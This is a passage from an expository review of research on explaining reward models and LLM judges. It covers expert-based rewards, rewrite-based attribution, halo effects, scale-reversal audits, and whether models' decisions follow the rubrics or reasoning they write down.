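Wang, Mu and colleagues tested whether the examples used to name an expert were ones where that expert mattered to the decision. They measured how often the expert and the whole model preferred the same response. They also made a counterfactual edit to the model itself, removing the expert and checking whether the model's choice changed. The table compares three ways of choosing examples from the same Reddit model, with results averaged over cut-offs from the top 1% to the top 10% of pairs.

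| Basis for choosing examples | Expert agrees with the whole model | Choice changes without the expert | Expert picks the response people preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing weight | 77.9% | 8.3% | 64.2% |
| Score difference | 85.6% | 7.5% | 64.9% |
| Contribution contrast | 93.4% | 7.9% | 78.9% |

Contribution contrast does best on agreement, partly because it selects examples where an expert's contrast is very large. The gap between two responses is the sum of all the experts' contrasts, so it tends to have the same sign as a very large one. Agreement can also be high when the experts are useless as explanations. In a version trained without the extra objectives, all 20 experts learned nearly the same preference. They agreed with the whole model 99.8% of the time, but removing one changed only 0.02% of the model's choices.

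The removal test is more direct evidence of influence, and contribution contrast has no advantage on it. Even on the pairs chosen to represent an expert, the model made the same choice about 92% of the time when that expert was removed. An explanation naming one expert as the deciding factor would therefore usually be wrong. The expert may still have had an effect, because several experts may have favoured the same response, each strongly enough to decide the choice alone.

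The removal results also vary a lot with the number of experts. Removing an expert changed 6.6% of choices with five experts, 0.06% with ten, 7.9% with 20 and 0.5% with 30. Wang, Mu and colleagues suggest that a model with few experts may come to rely on a single dominant one. With a different underlying reward model, the older method of training and naming experts by routing weights did better on removal (9.7% of choices changed, versus 7.9%) but much worse on agreement.

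The researchers also tested the descriptions on unseen pairs of responses. A language model judged which response better fitted an expert's description, and the researchers correlated these judgements with the contribution contrasts. The correlation was 0.42 on Reddit and 0.36 on 700K, compared with 0.34 and 0.26 for the older routing-based model. A perfect correlation would be 1, so the descriptions capture a limited part of what the experts do. Five human annotators also rated the new descriptions highest, which is evidence that these are plausible.

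The model was slightly less accurate than the older one. It picked the preferred response 68.6% of the time on Reddit, compared with 70.4% for the older model, and 83.6% of the time on 700K, compared with 84.4%. Wang, Mu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are indirect. The tests can't establish that a description is complete, or that an expert corresponds to one meaningful preference, because nobody knows the true structure of the preferences in the data.

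### Explaining a single reward from outside

A researcher can find out what a scalar reward model responds to, even though it outputs only a single number. The simplest way is to compare the average reward of long answers with that of short ones, but long answers may also be more accurate or better written, so the difference doesn't isolate length. A better way is to have a language model lengthen an answer without changing anything else, and measure how the reward changes.

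Language models rarely change nothing else. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, found that GPT-4o corrects typing errors even when told to leave them alone. Their solution is to rewrite twice. They first make a short answer longer, then have the model shorten the longer version again, and compare the two rewrites with each other. Both have had the same tidying, so its effect should cancel out:

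effect of length = reward(longer rewrite) − reward(rewrite shortened again)

In one of their examples, ArmoRM's total reward was 0.117 for a roughly typed answer about video games, 0.155 for a longer rewrite, and 0.147 for a shortened version of that rewrite. Length therefore accounts for only about 0.007 of the 0.038 gain, and most of the rest probably came from cleaner writing.

Reber and colleagues checked the method on a case where they expected no effect. They added typing errors to film reviews that began with a vowel and measured how much the opening letter affected a reward model's score. When they compared originals with single rewrites, opening vowels appeared to lower the score, and the apparent effect grew as they added more errors. The double rewrite gave an effect close to zero however many errors they added. On widely used reward models, it also gave much smaller effects of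 length than simple averages did, and they suggest that the well-known preference for long answers may be partly due to poor measurement. Their proof that the method works assumes that the accidental changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and that they add to the reward separately from the attribute under study.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewriting to compare reward models with people. They tested four scalar reward models on length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness, using 100 questions per feature. Each question had two answers meant to differ in only one feature, and three people chose between them. On average, the models' choices conflicted with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. The rate exceeded 50% for jargon and vagueness but was only about 15% for lists, because people liked lists too.

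Bharadwaj and colleagues also traced some of these preferences to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs where only one answer used a list, annotators had chosen that answer 65.5% of the time. When only one answer used jargon, they had chosen it 54.4% of the time. After further training on pairs where the answer with the exaggerated feature was rejected, the models' rate of disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their performance on RewardBench stayed about the same.

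Researchers can also correct a scalar reward without retraining it. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, exploit the fact that many scalar reward models end in the same kind of layer as ArmoRM, a weighted sum of features, but with one output. They use rewrites and measured differences between responses to find a direction C in the features that goes with an attribute such as length. They then subtract part of the final layer's weights w along that direction:

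new w = w − λ × (w · C)/(C · C) × C

λ sets the strength of the edit. For a new dataset, the system identifies the attributes that most affect the rewards and applies the corresponding edits, without data on which responses people preferred. Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy on three tests of bias by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points. A developer can therefore reduce a known bias in a scalar reward if the list includes the attribute and the developer has access to the network's features.

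Average effects and edits of this kind don't explain why one particular response beat another. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate language model to do that. It reads a pair of responses and writes short statements of what the reward model favoured, such as breaking a process into ordered steps. A statement passes if adding the behaviour to the losing response raises that response's reward and removing it from the winning response lowers that one's. In the best result across three reward models, 48.4% of statements passed. For the same reward model, 35.6% of GPT-4o's explanations passed, as did 21.1% of those from an older method with a fixed list of attributes. If rewriting moved rewards up or down at random, about 25% would pass.

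He and colleagues rewrite each response only once, so accidental tidying could raise the reward whether the rewrite adds or removes the attribute. Requiring the reward to rise when the attribute is added and fall when it is removed partly guards against this, since tidying would tend to make a response fail the removal test. More than half of the statements still fail at least one test.

ArmoRM has a clear advantage here because its formula divides the reward gap between any two responses exactly among its 19 scores, without rewriting either response. But those scores are outputs of the network, and only an experiment can show what they respond to. Reber and colleagues applied their method to ArmoRM's total reward, as they did to scalar models. The same method could test each score, for instance by making an answer less honest and checking whether the honesty score falls.

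## Does an attribute score measure what its name says?

ArmoRM's weighted sum and the distance rule of Adams and colleagues are both exact, but exact arithmetic uses a mislabelled score in the same way as a correct one. Suppose a patient asks whether to finish some leftover antibiotics. Answer A is friendly, fluent and mostly wrong, while answer B is curt and right. The user gives accuracy a weight of 0.6 and warmth a weight of 0.4. The first row of the table has the scores a careful person would give. The second row has scores from an automatic scorer that rates A 0.8 and B 0.5 overall, and each score is halfway between the careful person's score and that overall rating. All the numbers are invented.

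| | A, warmth | A, accuracy | B, warmth | B, accuracy | Total for A | Total for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reading | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Mixed with the overall impression | 0.85 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.60 |

The choice changes from B to A, although the labels, weights and rule are the same. The weights also have less influence. With the careful scores, B wins if accuracy has a weight above about 0.45, but with the mixed scores it must be above about 0.73. If every score repeated the overall impression, the weights would have no effect, and the system would be a scalar reward with several labels.

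### One impression behind several scores

Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Thorndike documented it in human raters in 1920. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites that history as a reason to give LLM judges (language models that rate or compare answers) one criterion at a time.

Halo is hard to measure because good qualities often go together. A student who argues well usually spells well too, so a high correlation between two scores may be correct. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) therefore uses a statistical model to account for the quality of each essay, the severity of each judge and the difficulty of each criterion, then examines the remaining errors. If a judge's remaining errors on two criteria rise and fall together, something common to both is affecting the scores.

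Twelve LLM judges scored 977 Portuguese exam essays on five criteria, three times each. The correlation between the leftover errors averaged 0.26 and ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Six of the cheaper judges then scored again with a separate call for each criterion. Their median correlation fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six. Sunkavalli had not planned this test in advance and treats it as exploratory.

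It isn't clear that LLM judges are more prone to halo than people. Sunkavalli's planned comparison suggested that they were at least as prone to it as trained raters, but the judges and the people had scored different essays on different criteria. When the judges scored the same English essays as the people, on the same traits, they showed less halo. On one set of essays, the judges' median on the halo measure was 0.19, while the two human raters had 0.36 and 0.47. The measure also depends heavily on which raters are included in the statistical model, and Sunkavalli considers the question open.

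Scoring criteria separately also seems to make the verdicts more accurate. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *RubricEval*, tested judges on single yes-or-no criteria from rubrics, which are lists of criteria for grading an answer. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, accuracy was 82.2% when it checked one criterion per call and 70.4% when it checked the whole list at once. For a smaller open model, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. (These are averages of the accuracy on criteria the answer met and on those it failed, so guessing gives 50%.)

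The benchmark probably exaggerates this gap because its design puts whole-list judging at a disadvantage. Pan and colleagues kept only the criteria on which four models had disagreed when judging the whole list at once, and they took the correct labels from later rounds of judging each criterion alone.

Adams and colleagues use a separate prompt for each attribute, which should limit halo. ArmoRM lacks this protection because it computes all 19 scores from the same features in one pass. Separate prompts don't eliminate halo, though, because the model still reads the whole answer each time and can form the same general impression of it.

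### Criteria that run together

A score can also track a different criterion from the one in its name. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) reviews evidence that LLM judges confuse fluency with relevance and often use their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt. It describes this confusion as a failure of discriminant validity, which requires that a measure of one quality not pick up a different one. Unlike halo, the confusion can affect just two scores.

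*Curse of Knowledge* (2025) uses the term "criteria entanglement bias" for judges' tendency to give similar scores across dimensions even when an answer is objectively weaker on some of them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) argues that each added dimension creates more opportunities for such interference. A longer list of attributes may therefore look more informative while its individual scores become less distinct.

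A score can also be misleading because the rubric defines the attribute badly. Chen and colleagues report that rubrics written by language models tend to focus on surface features such as format and length and neglect the user's unstated requirements. A judge could therefore apply a model-written "quality" rubric perfectly and still mostly measure formatting. On 1,147 difficult comparisons, replacing model-written rubrics with human-written ones improved judges' accuracy by an average of 27%.

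One way to test whether a judge uses a criterion is to reverse it. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did this with 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a set of medical questions with rubrics. A language model rewrote the criterion to mean the opposite, while the conversation and answer stayed the same. An answer that passes "advises seeing a doctor" should fail "does not advise seeing a doctor", but the verdict changed in only 16.8% of pairs with answers from Gemma and 32.2% of pairs with answers from Llama.

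Some of the unchanged verdicts may be correct. An answer can fail both "uses a warm tone" and "uses a cold tone", and the 7-billion-parameter model that wrote the reversals may have produced other such opposites. The researchers checked the pairs by hand, but only qualitatively. Still, faulty reversals would have to be very common to explain why about four in five verdicts stayed the same with Gemma. More likely, the judge was often responding to whether the answer seemed good.

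### Information that leaks into a score

Training can also let unrelated information into a score. Laguna and colleagues warn about this leakage in concept bottleneck models. Suppose people prefer polite answers, but the model scores readability and not politeness. It can predict their preferences better by scoring polite answers slightly higher on readability, say 0.80 instead of 0.75. Politeness then affects the decision through the readability score.

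A prompted judge has no final layer that pushes its scores in this way, but irrelevant features can still influence them. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) calls this "distracted evaluation" and defines it with a simple comparison. Take a prompt x, an answer y and a criterion p. Change a feature f of the answer that has nothing to do with p, which gives a new answer y_f. The judge is distracted if its rating R changes:

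R(y | x, p) ≠ R(y_f | x, p)

For example, a researcher could put an answer's sentences into bullet points and check whether its accuracy score rises. As with the rewrites of Reber and colleagues, it is hard to make an edit that changes nothing else.

### Reversing the scale

Researchers can test a judge without rewriting the answer by changing only the numbers in the rubric. If 5 means "excellent" and 1 means "very poor", they can swap the two numbers and keep the criterion the same. A judge that follows the descriptions will then give a different number with the same meaning. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, used this test on seven LLM judges and five benchmarks.

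Each judge scored every answer three times, twice with the normal scale and once with the reversed one. The researchers converted the reversed scores back by subtracting them from 6 on a five-point scale, so that a 2 became a 4, or from 11 on a ten-point scale.

They needed the second normal run because LLM judges don't always repeat their own scores, even with the randomness setting at zero. Some disagreement between the normal and reversed runs would occur anyway. Kim and colleagues therefore calculate a deficit:

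deficit = agreement between the two normal runs − agreement between the normal and reversed runs

On SummEval, a set of news summaries with human ratings, agreement after the reversal (the share of answers with exactly the same score) was 80.8% for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 81.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In repeat runs with the normal scale, Gemma gave the same score 97.7% of the time, so its deficit is 16.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 did so only 86.2% of the time, so its deficit is about 4 points. Gemma's scores are therefore very consistent across repeat runs but quite sensitive to the direction of the scale.

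The other judges were two Qwen3.5 models, with 27 and 122 billion parameters, and three OpenAI models: gpt-oss-120B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 mini. The table gives the smallest and largest deficits among the seven.

| Benchmark | What the judges scored | Scale | Range of deficits, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval | 1,600 summaries, on coherence, consistency and relevance | 1–5 | 2.7 to 24.9 |
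| BiGGen-Bench | 2,780 responses, each with its own rubric | 1–5 | 0.8 to 24.2 |
| MT-Bench | 960 responses in conversations of several turns | 1–10 | 6.7 to 33.3 |
| JudgeBench | 620 pairs in which one response is correct | 1–5 | 0.0 to 16.1 |
| RewardBench | 800 pairs, on overall quality including safety | 1–5 | 1.7 to 22.2 |

The deficit was above zero in 34 of the 35 combinations of judge and benchmark. It was above 2 points in 30 of them, and Kim and colleagues treat 2 points as the practical margin for noise. In 25 of those 30, the confidence interval also excluded zero. The larger Qwen model, with 122 billion parameters, had a bigger deficit than the 27-billion-parameter one on four of the five benchmarks. The MT-Bench figures are not comparable with the others because exact agreement is harder to reach on a ten-point scale.

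The effect also depended on the attribute. On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on consistency, which asks whether the source article supports the summary, and their largest on coherence or relevance. Kim and colleagues hypothesize that a judge is steadier when it can check a criterion against a text. Safety doesn't fit this hypothesis, because it had the second-largest average deficit on BiGGen-Bench despite fairly explicit criteria. If the hypothesis is right, scores for care or fairness would be among the less trustworthy, since a judge has no source article to check them against.

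We can't tell from a deficit which direction of the scale is wrong. Judges have seen far more scales on which 5 is good, so they may misapply the reversed scale even if their normal scores are sound. The deficit also counts a change from 4 to 5 the same as a change from 1 to 5. The audit does show that the wording of the criterion doesn't fully determine the score.

Kim and colleagues propose averaging the normal score and the converted reversed score. Compared with a single normal run, the average agreed better with human ratings in 13 of 14 combinations on SummEval and BiGGen-Bench, though rank correlation rose by at most 0.04. On the three pairwise benchmarks, accuracy rose in 17 of 21 combinations, and nine of those gains were clearly above zero.

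However, averaging any two runs can reduce noise, so Kim and colleagues also compared the mixed average with averages of two normal runs and of two reversed runs, using the four open models. The mixed average did not clearly beat both in any of the 20 combinations. Gemma's accuracy on RewardBench was 2.8 points higher with the mixed average than with two normal runs, but only 0.2 points higher than with two reversed runs, so nearly all of that gain came from using the reversed scale.

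Averaging the scores from the normal and reversed scales removes dependence on one arbitrary direction, but it can't make a bad score meaningful. If a judge writes 4 for every answer on both scales, each answer gets 4 on the normal scale and 2 after the reversed score is converted. The average is always 3, which contains no information about the answers.

### What agreement with people can show

There is good evidence that LLM judges can apply many criteria much as people do. Pan and colleagues had two people label 506 combinations of instruction, response and criterion, chosen from cases where LLM judges had disagreed. Four strong models then judged the same combinations. When all four agreed, their verdict matched the human label 96.6% of the time, but when they disagreed, the majority vote matched it only 69.5% of the time.

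The benchmark has 3,486 judgements, split into easy and hard. Strong judges score close to 90% on the easy part. On the hard part, OpenAI's GPT-4o, which many benchmarks have used as their judge, falls from 84.4% to 56.0%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 55.7%. Gemini 3 Pro reaches 83.0% and OpenAI's o3 reaches 84.8%, although o3 has an unfair advantage because it helped decide the labels. These figures are for disputed criteria rather than typical ones. The labels are also imperfect, and matched new human judgements in 85% of a sample of 160.

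Scorers can agree more easily when a criterion describes observable behaviour. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) studies the values that AI agents show when a task brings two values into conflict. Each rubric item describes the behaviour that earns a score of 0, 1 or 2, so the LLM judge matches an action to a description instead of deciding how much "security" the agent showed. A person can check that score against the record of what the agent did. Psychologists proofread the items and rewrote unsound ones, and they had to judge separately whether the behaviour expresses the value when they approved each item.

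High agreement with people does not show what a score responds to. If the more caring answer is also the longer one in 90 of 100 pairs, a "care" score that measures only length will agree with people on 90% of the pairs. Only the other ten pairs can reveal this, and a random sample may contain few of them. If a chatbot later learns to write long answers because they score well, pairs in which the longer answer is not the more caring one will become common, and agreement will fall sharply. Controlled changes to the answer, the criterion or the scale therefore provide evidence that more human labels of the same kind would not.

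Agreement statistics can also fail to show that a judge's scores are too high or too low on average. Correlation, for example, depends only on how scores vary around their average. In Sunkavalli's study, all twelve judges had similar correlations with the human scores, between 0.47 and 0.56. Yet on a scale of 0 to 1,000, Llama 3.3 scored the essays 30 points above the human reference on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it.

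Whether a uniform scoring bias changes the decision depends on the aggregation rule. If a judge scores every answer 0.2 too low on care, a weighted sum lowers both totals equally and picks the same winner. A distance rule, which picks the answer closest to a target, may pick a different one. If the target is 0.5 and the correct scores are 0.5 and 0.7, this judge gives 0.3 and 0.5, so the rule picks the second answer instead of the first. A model update can cause the same kind of error, since the change from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 alone lowered the essay scores by 133 points.

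### Same ratings, different winners

Raters who agree on the attributes may still disagree about which answer is better. They might all find one answer more cautious and the other more direct, but choose differently because some value caution more. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens by collecting attribute judgements separately from overall choices.

Twenty-one LLM judges compared 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. For each pair, they chose the better response and said which response had more of each of 87 attributes, including clarity, correctness and level of detail. They considered one attribute at a time and saw the responses in both orders, which took 182.7 million calls.

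| Pairs of responses | Raters | Agreement on the better response | Agreement on attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full collection (50,013) | 21 LLM judges | 74.0% | 88.2% |
| Pairs that divided the judges (11,524) | 21 LLM judges | 49.8% | 84.3% |
| Selected cases that divided the models (21) | 7 people | 57.6% | 92.8% |

The low agreement in the third column of the second row is partly due to how the researchers selected those pairs, but the high agreement on attributes is not. The human study is too small to reveal much about people in general. In one case given to the models, 19 judges compared two home-workout plans. All 19 found the second more specific, and all 18 with a consistent view on insight found the first more insightful, but the 19 split 8 to 11 on which was better.

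Pairs of judges agreed on attributes 91.9% of the time when they chose the same winner and 85.9% of the time when they chose different ones. These figures exclude two judges with a strong bias towards one position, and count only attributes on which each judge gave the same definite answer in both orders. That filter raises agreement by removing many close calls.

Agreement also varied widely by attribute. When two judges chose different winners, they agreed on harmfulness 91.5% of the time, but on final-answer correctness only 66.0% and on factual accuracy 64.2%. Judges may choose different winners because they disagree about the facts. A halo effect would produce the same pattern, with each judge rating the response it prefers as more correct. Oddly, agreement on hallucination rate was 89.2%, though it sounds much like factual accuracy. Judges may treat the two names as different questions,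 or the filter may have left only obvious cases of hallucination.

Cao and colleagues then estimated each attribute's weight in each judge's overall choices by fitting a statistical model that predicts those choices from the judge's attribute judgements. The weights were stable across two halves of the data but differed considerably between judges. The researchers also fitted new weights to the datasets' own labels of the better response, keeping the attribute judgements the same. Average accuracy on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved.

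That gain shows that the attribute scores help predict which response people prefer or a benchmark labels as better. It doesn't show that each score measures the attribute it's named after, because the fitting procedure gives weight to any score that predicts the labels.

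## Does the decision follow the attributes the model wrote down?

Adams and colleagues compute the choice from the scores in code, but many systems leave the choice to the language model. The model fills in an intermediate structure, such as a rubric, a checklist or a set of scores, and then writes its verdict. Developers like this arrangement because a teacher or doctor could correct one item and get a corrected decision. Somov and colleagues tested whether such corrections change the decision, using tasks where the structure allows only one right answer.

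### Changing one item on a rubric

Suppose a model grades a chemistry answer on six items worth 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2 points. It marks every item except the third as met and gives a grade of 7, the correct sum. A researcher then changes the last item to "not met", leaves the student's answer unchanged and asks for the grade again. The correct grade is now 5. If the model still gives 7, it has not used the edited rubric, while a grade of 6 means it reacted to the change but got the sum wrong.

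These weights are invented, but the experiment worked the same way. The model first wrote a structure and a decision. The researchers then edited the structure and put it back as the start of the model's reply, leaving only the grade for the model to fill in. In one case from the paper, where every item counted for one point, the model had marked seven of eight items as met and given a 7. After the researchers changed one item to "not met", it correctly gave a 6.

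If the structure in the model's first attempt was right, the researchers changed it so that it implied a different decision, which they call a counterfactual intervention. If it was wrong, they replaced it with the correct one, which they call a correction.

They used two measures of faithfulness. Let C(m) be the decision that a structure m implies, and let y be the model's decision. Let m\* be the edited structure, and let y\* be the model's new decision.

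agreement before the edit = share of cases where y = C(m)

agreement before and after = share of cases where y = C(m) and y\* = C(m\*)

The second measure can't be higher than the first. The gap between them is the share of cases where the model's decision matched its own structure but not the edited one. The first measure alone is weak evidence of faithfulness, like any agreement between a reason and a decision.

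### How often the decision changed

The researchers tested 12 open models from the Qwen 3, Llama 3, Falcon 3 and Gemma 2 families, with between 1.7 billion and 235 billion parameters. They used four tasks:

- In RiceChem, the model fills in a rubric for a student's chemistry answer and gives a grade.
- In AVeriTeC, it answers yes-or-no questions about the evidence for a claim, then decides whether the evidence supports or refutes the claim.
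- In TabFact, it turns a statement about a table into a formal query and gives the result of running that query.
- In CRUXEval, it lists the value of each variable as a short Python function runs, then gives the function's output.

The table shows results averaged across the 12 models. The last column divides the second measure by the first to show how much of the initial agreement remained after the edit.

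| Task | Cases | Agreement before the edit | Agreement before and after | Share that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading (RiceChem) | 1,233 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 72% |
| Fact-checking (AVeriTeC) | 178 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 65% |
| Statements about tables (TabFact) | 1,252 | 0.29 | 0.22 | 75% |
| Code traces (CRUXEval) | 788 | 0.46 | 0.23 | 49% |

For fact-checking, Somov and colleagues report that agreement fell from about 0.72 to 0.49 after the edit, which matches the average when the largest model is excluded. With or without that model, agreement fell by about a third.

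The structures clearly had some influence, since the models often gave the new answer that an edited structure required, but not reliably enough for a person to steer decisions this way. The small gap on TabFact is not a good sign, because the models rarely agreed with their own queries in the first place. The smallest Llama model had a gap of zero there because it scored 0.00 on both measures.

### When the model can do without the structure

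Larger models did better on some tasks and worse on others. Qwen-3 32B fell only from 0.85 to 0.75 on chemistry grading, but from 0.66 to 0.24 on code traces. The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, fell from 0.74 to 0.16 on code traces.

This is probably because the grading task requires the rubric, while the code task can be done without the trace. A grade is the sum of the rubric's items, and the points for each item can't be worked out from a student's answer, so a model has to use the rubric. More capable models add up the items more reliably. The gap on grading was 0.27 for the smallest Qwen model and 0.10 for the 32-billion-parameter one.

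In the code task, the function and its input stay in the prompt after a researcher edits the trace. In one of the paper's examples, a function adds 1 to x and doubles the result. With x = 3, the trace shows y = 4 and the output is 8. If the researcher changes the trace to y = 7, it implies an output of 14. A model that is good at code can still compute 8 directly from the function, so greater ability makes it easier to bypass the trace. Accuracy on these problems rose from 26% for the smallest Qwen model to 71% for the largest.

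In fact-checking, a model can also reach a verdict without using the checklist, because the prompt includes the claim and explanations of the evidence. Eleven of the models averaged 82% accuracy when they gave a verdict without a checklist and 61% when they filled one in first.

Jia and Mu (2026) test this explanation more directly in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*. They took questions that a model had answered correctly, changed one step of its written reasoning, deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. When they changed a number or an arithmetic operation, Gemma-2 9B gave a wrong answer in 3.9% of cases on school maths problems and 64.5% on harder multi-step arithmetic. They also changed the reasoning on multiple-choice questions in 29 subjects. The share of wrong answers ranged from 7.5% in high-school psychology to 53.7% in global facts, although the question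 format and types of edit were the same across subjects.

The model therefore seems to depend on its written steps mainly when it can't easily reach the answer without them, which fits the earlier results of Lanham and colleagues. Jia and Mu measure difficulty by how often the model itself gets the questions right, so a stronger model might solve the same arithmetic problems without relying on its written steps. They tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, so they could not check whether this happens in larger ones.

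### Is it wrong to ignore a false edit?

If the edited rubric says that a student never mentioned electron repulsion, but the student's answer plainly discusses it, a careful grader might trust the answer over the rubric. In the code example, the function really returns 8. The standard prompts also didn't tell the models that anyone might edit the structure, and Somov and colleagues acknowledge that a model could treat the conflict as a mistake in the prompt.

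Some researchers count this kind of resistance as a success, and by their standard a model that followed the edited trace to 14 would have failed. Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, inserted faulty steps, made-up facts and irrelevant text into the reasoning of nine open reasoning models. They used only problems that all nine had solved. The models usually still reached the right answer, and larger models generally recovered more often.

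The models' response to corrections is harder to defend. A correction agrees with the evidence, so a model that resisted only false edits should follow corrections more often than counterfactual interventions. Most of the models in Somov and colleagues' study followed corrections less often, especially on grading and on statements about tables. Correction cases may be harder, since the model's first structure was wrong, but they are also the cases where a teacher or doctor would want to step in.

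Jia and Mu also separate cases where the model openly rejects an edit by pointing out the error from cases where it silently carries on as if the error weren't there. On the school maths problems, they classified 94.5% of continuations as silent and only 1.6% as open corrections. That division depends heavily on the instructions given to the LLM judge that classified them. Across all the datasets, the silent share of continuations that avoided the error ranged from 4.0% to 89.2% under four versions of the instructions. Two human annotators found more silent cases than the judge did with the main version.

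Somov and colleagues let the models fill in only the final answer, so a model couldn't object to the edited rubric. Their test therefore can't distinguish a model that sensibly refused to follow the rubric from one that failed to read it. It also can't show that a model ignored its original rubric, because the model may have used it until the edited version conflicted with the evidence.

In each case, though, someone who relies on the rubric sees items that add up to 5 next to a grade of 7. The grade may be right, but the rubric doesn't explain it, and correcting an item may not change the grade.

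### Stronger instructions and further training

If the models resisted edits because the edits looked like mistakes, clearer instructions should help. Somov and colleagues tested this with a prompt that warned of possible edits and told the model to trust the structure over the original input. A stronger version called the structure "THE ULTIMATE TRUTH" and told the model to follow it even when it contradicted common sense.

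This helped some large models with fact-checking. Under the strongest instructions, agreement before and after the edit rose from 0.50 to 0.76 for Qwen-3 32B and from 0.59 to 0.75 for Llama-3.1 70B, so some of their earlier resistance may have been sensible. But on grading, the same instructions lowered Qwen-3 32B's score from 0.75 to 0.70. They had little effect on most models' results for tables and code.

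The largest Qwen model improved from 0.70 to 0.86 on grading and fell from 0.10 to 0.01 on fact-checking. Its fact-checking accuracy also dropped from 40% to 0%. There are only two possible verdicts, so an accuracy of 0% probably means that the model stopped answering in the required format. Such replies count as unfaithful under these measures, even though they reveal little about whether the model used its checklist.

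The researchers also trained two 8-billion-parameter models with direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one reply over another. The preferred reply followed the edited structure, and the other kept the original answer. This training changes the decision to fit what the model wrote, unlike training for accurate self-report.

The table shows the results for Qwen-3 8B. In each cell, the first number is agreement before the edit and the second is agreement before and after.

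| Task | Standard prompt | Strongest instructions | Preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry grading | 0.63, 0.52 | 0.74, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.73 |
| Fact-checking | 0.72, 0.31 | 0.44, 0.21 | 0.93, 0.29 |
| Statements about tables | 0.28, 0.19 | 0.30, 0.19 | 0.33, 0.26 |
| Code traces | 0.55, 0.30 | 0.54, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.37 |

The largest gain from training was on grading, from 0.52 to 0.73, but almost all of it came from better agreement before the edit. The gap between the two measures was 0.11 with the standard prompt and 0.13 after training. Training made the model better at adding up its own rubric, but there is little sign that it made the model more responsive to changes.

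On fact-checking, training raised the model's accuracy from 63% to 92% and its initial agreement from 0.72 to 0.93, but agreement both before and after the edit fell slightly, from 0.31 to 0.29. A developer who checked only accuracy and initial agreement would have concluded that the training worked. On tables and code, a larger share of the initial agreement survived the edit than before training, so the model became somewhat more responsive on those tasks.

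The other model, Llama-3.1 8B, barely improved on grading (0.27 to 0.29). On code it rose from 0.22 to 0.34, but the results varied widely across three training runs, mainly because the model had trouble keeping to the output format.

### Giving the last step to a tool

The most effective remedy was to have a software tool do the final calculation instead of the model. The model still fills in the checklist, but then copies its true and false entries into a request to the tool, which computes the grade. It copies its query in the table task and its trace in the code task. After editing the checklist, query or trace, the researchers check whether the tool's result matches the edited version.

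Across eight models, the remaining gap was below 0.03 in most combinations of model and task. The main exceptions were small models on chemistry grading, where the gap was still 0.26 for Gemma-2 2B and 0.18 for Falcon-3 3B. Somov and colleagues suggest that these models had trouble writing a correct request.

It is hard to tell how much the tool narrowed the gap, because the paper reports different starting gaps for this experiment and for its main results. For Qwen-3 8B on fact-checking, for example, the starting gap is 0.63 in the tool experiment and 0.41 in the main results.

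The small gaps show that the system's decision follows the edited structure, but not that the model reasons from it. To pass the test, the model only has to copy that structure into the request, and the tool then produces the decision. The model can copy "False" into a list without using it in any reasoning.

The tool also cannot show why the models failed without it. Somov and colleagues attribute much of the original gap to the difficulty of the calculation, but on code they conclude that capable models were bypassing the trace. The tool removes both problems at once, because the model no longer has to calculate anything and can no longer answer directly from the input.

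Using a tool may also make the decisions less accurate. Average accuracy fell from 49% to 28% on statements about tables, from 59% to 50% on fact-checking and from 40% to 30% on code, but barely changed on grading. Badly written requests probably explain part of the fall. Another likely cause is that the models' shortcuts had sometimes produced the right answer despite a faulty structure, whereas a tool reproduces the structure's mistakes exactly. A person who notices such a mistake can then find and correct the faulty item.

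### Models that reason before they answer

Somov and colleagues used only open models because they needed full control over the model's reply, which most closed models don't allow. They also turned off Qwen 3's reasoning mode to make the comparison fair, so their results may not apply to reasoning models.

Reasoning does make a large difference when a model only has to apply a rule to scores it is given. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) gave judges the exact results for two responses on five criteria, including correctness and concision. A response could win only if it was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. If each response was better on something, the judge had to answer "underdetermined". The prompt banned weights and majority votes.

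Without reasoning, six open models got every clear case right, but wrongly named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts. In the 577 cases where a model picked the same response after the researchers swapped the order of the two, it always picked the one that was better on more criteria, as if applying the banned majority vote. With reasoning turned on, three models, including two of the original six, broke the rule in only 2 of 9,720 judgements on conflicts.

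The researchers also gave the actual responses to GPT-6.1-sol, a frontier model, and asked it to judge the criteria itself. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner in 400 presentations of conflicting pairs. When the prompt left the trade-offs open, it named a winner in 176 presentations, and in 119 of those it didn't state the assumption it had used to choose between the criteria. Without that assumption, either response could win on the scores, so a reader couldn't check whether the verdict followed from them.

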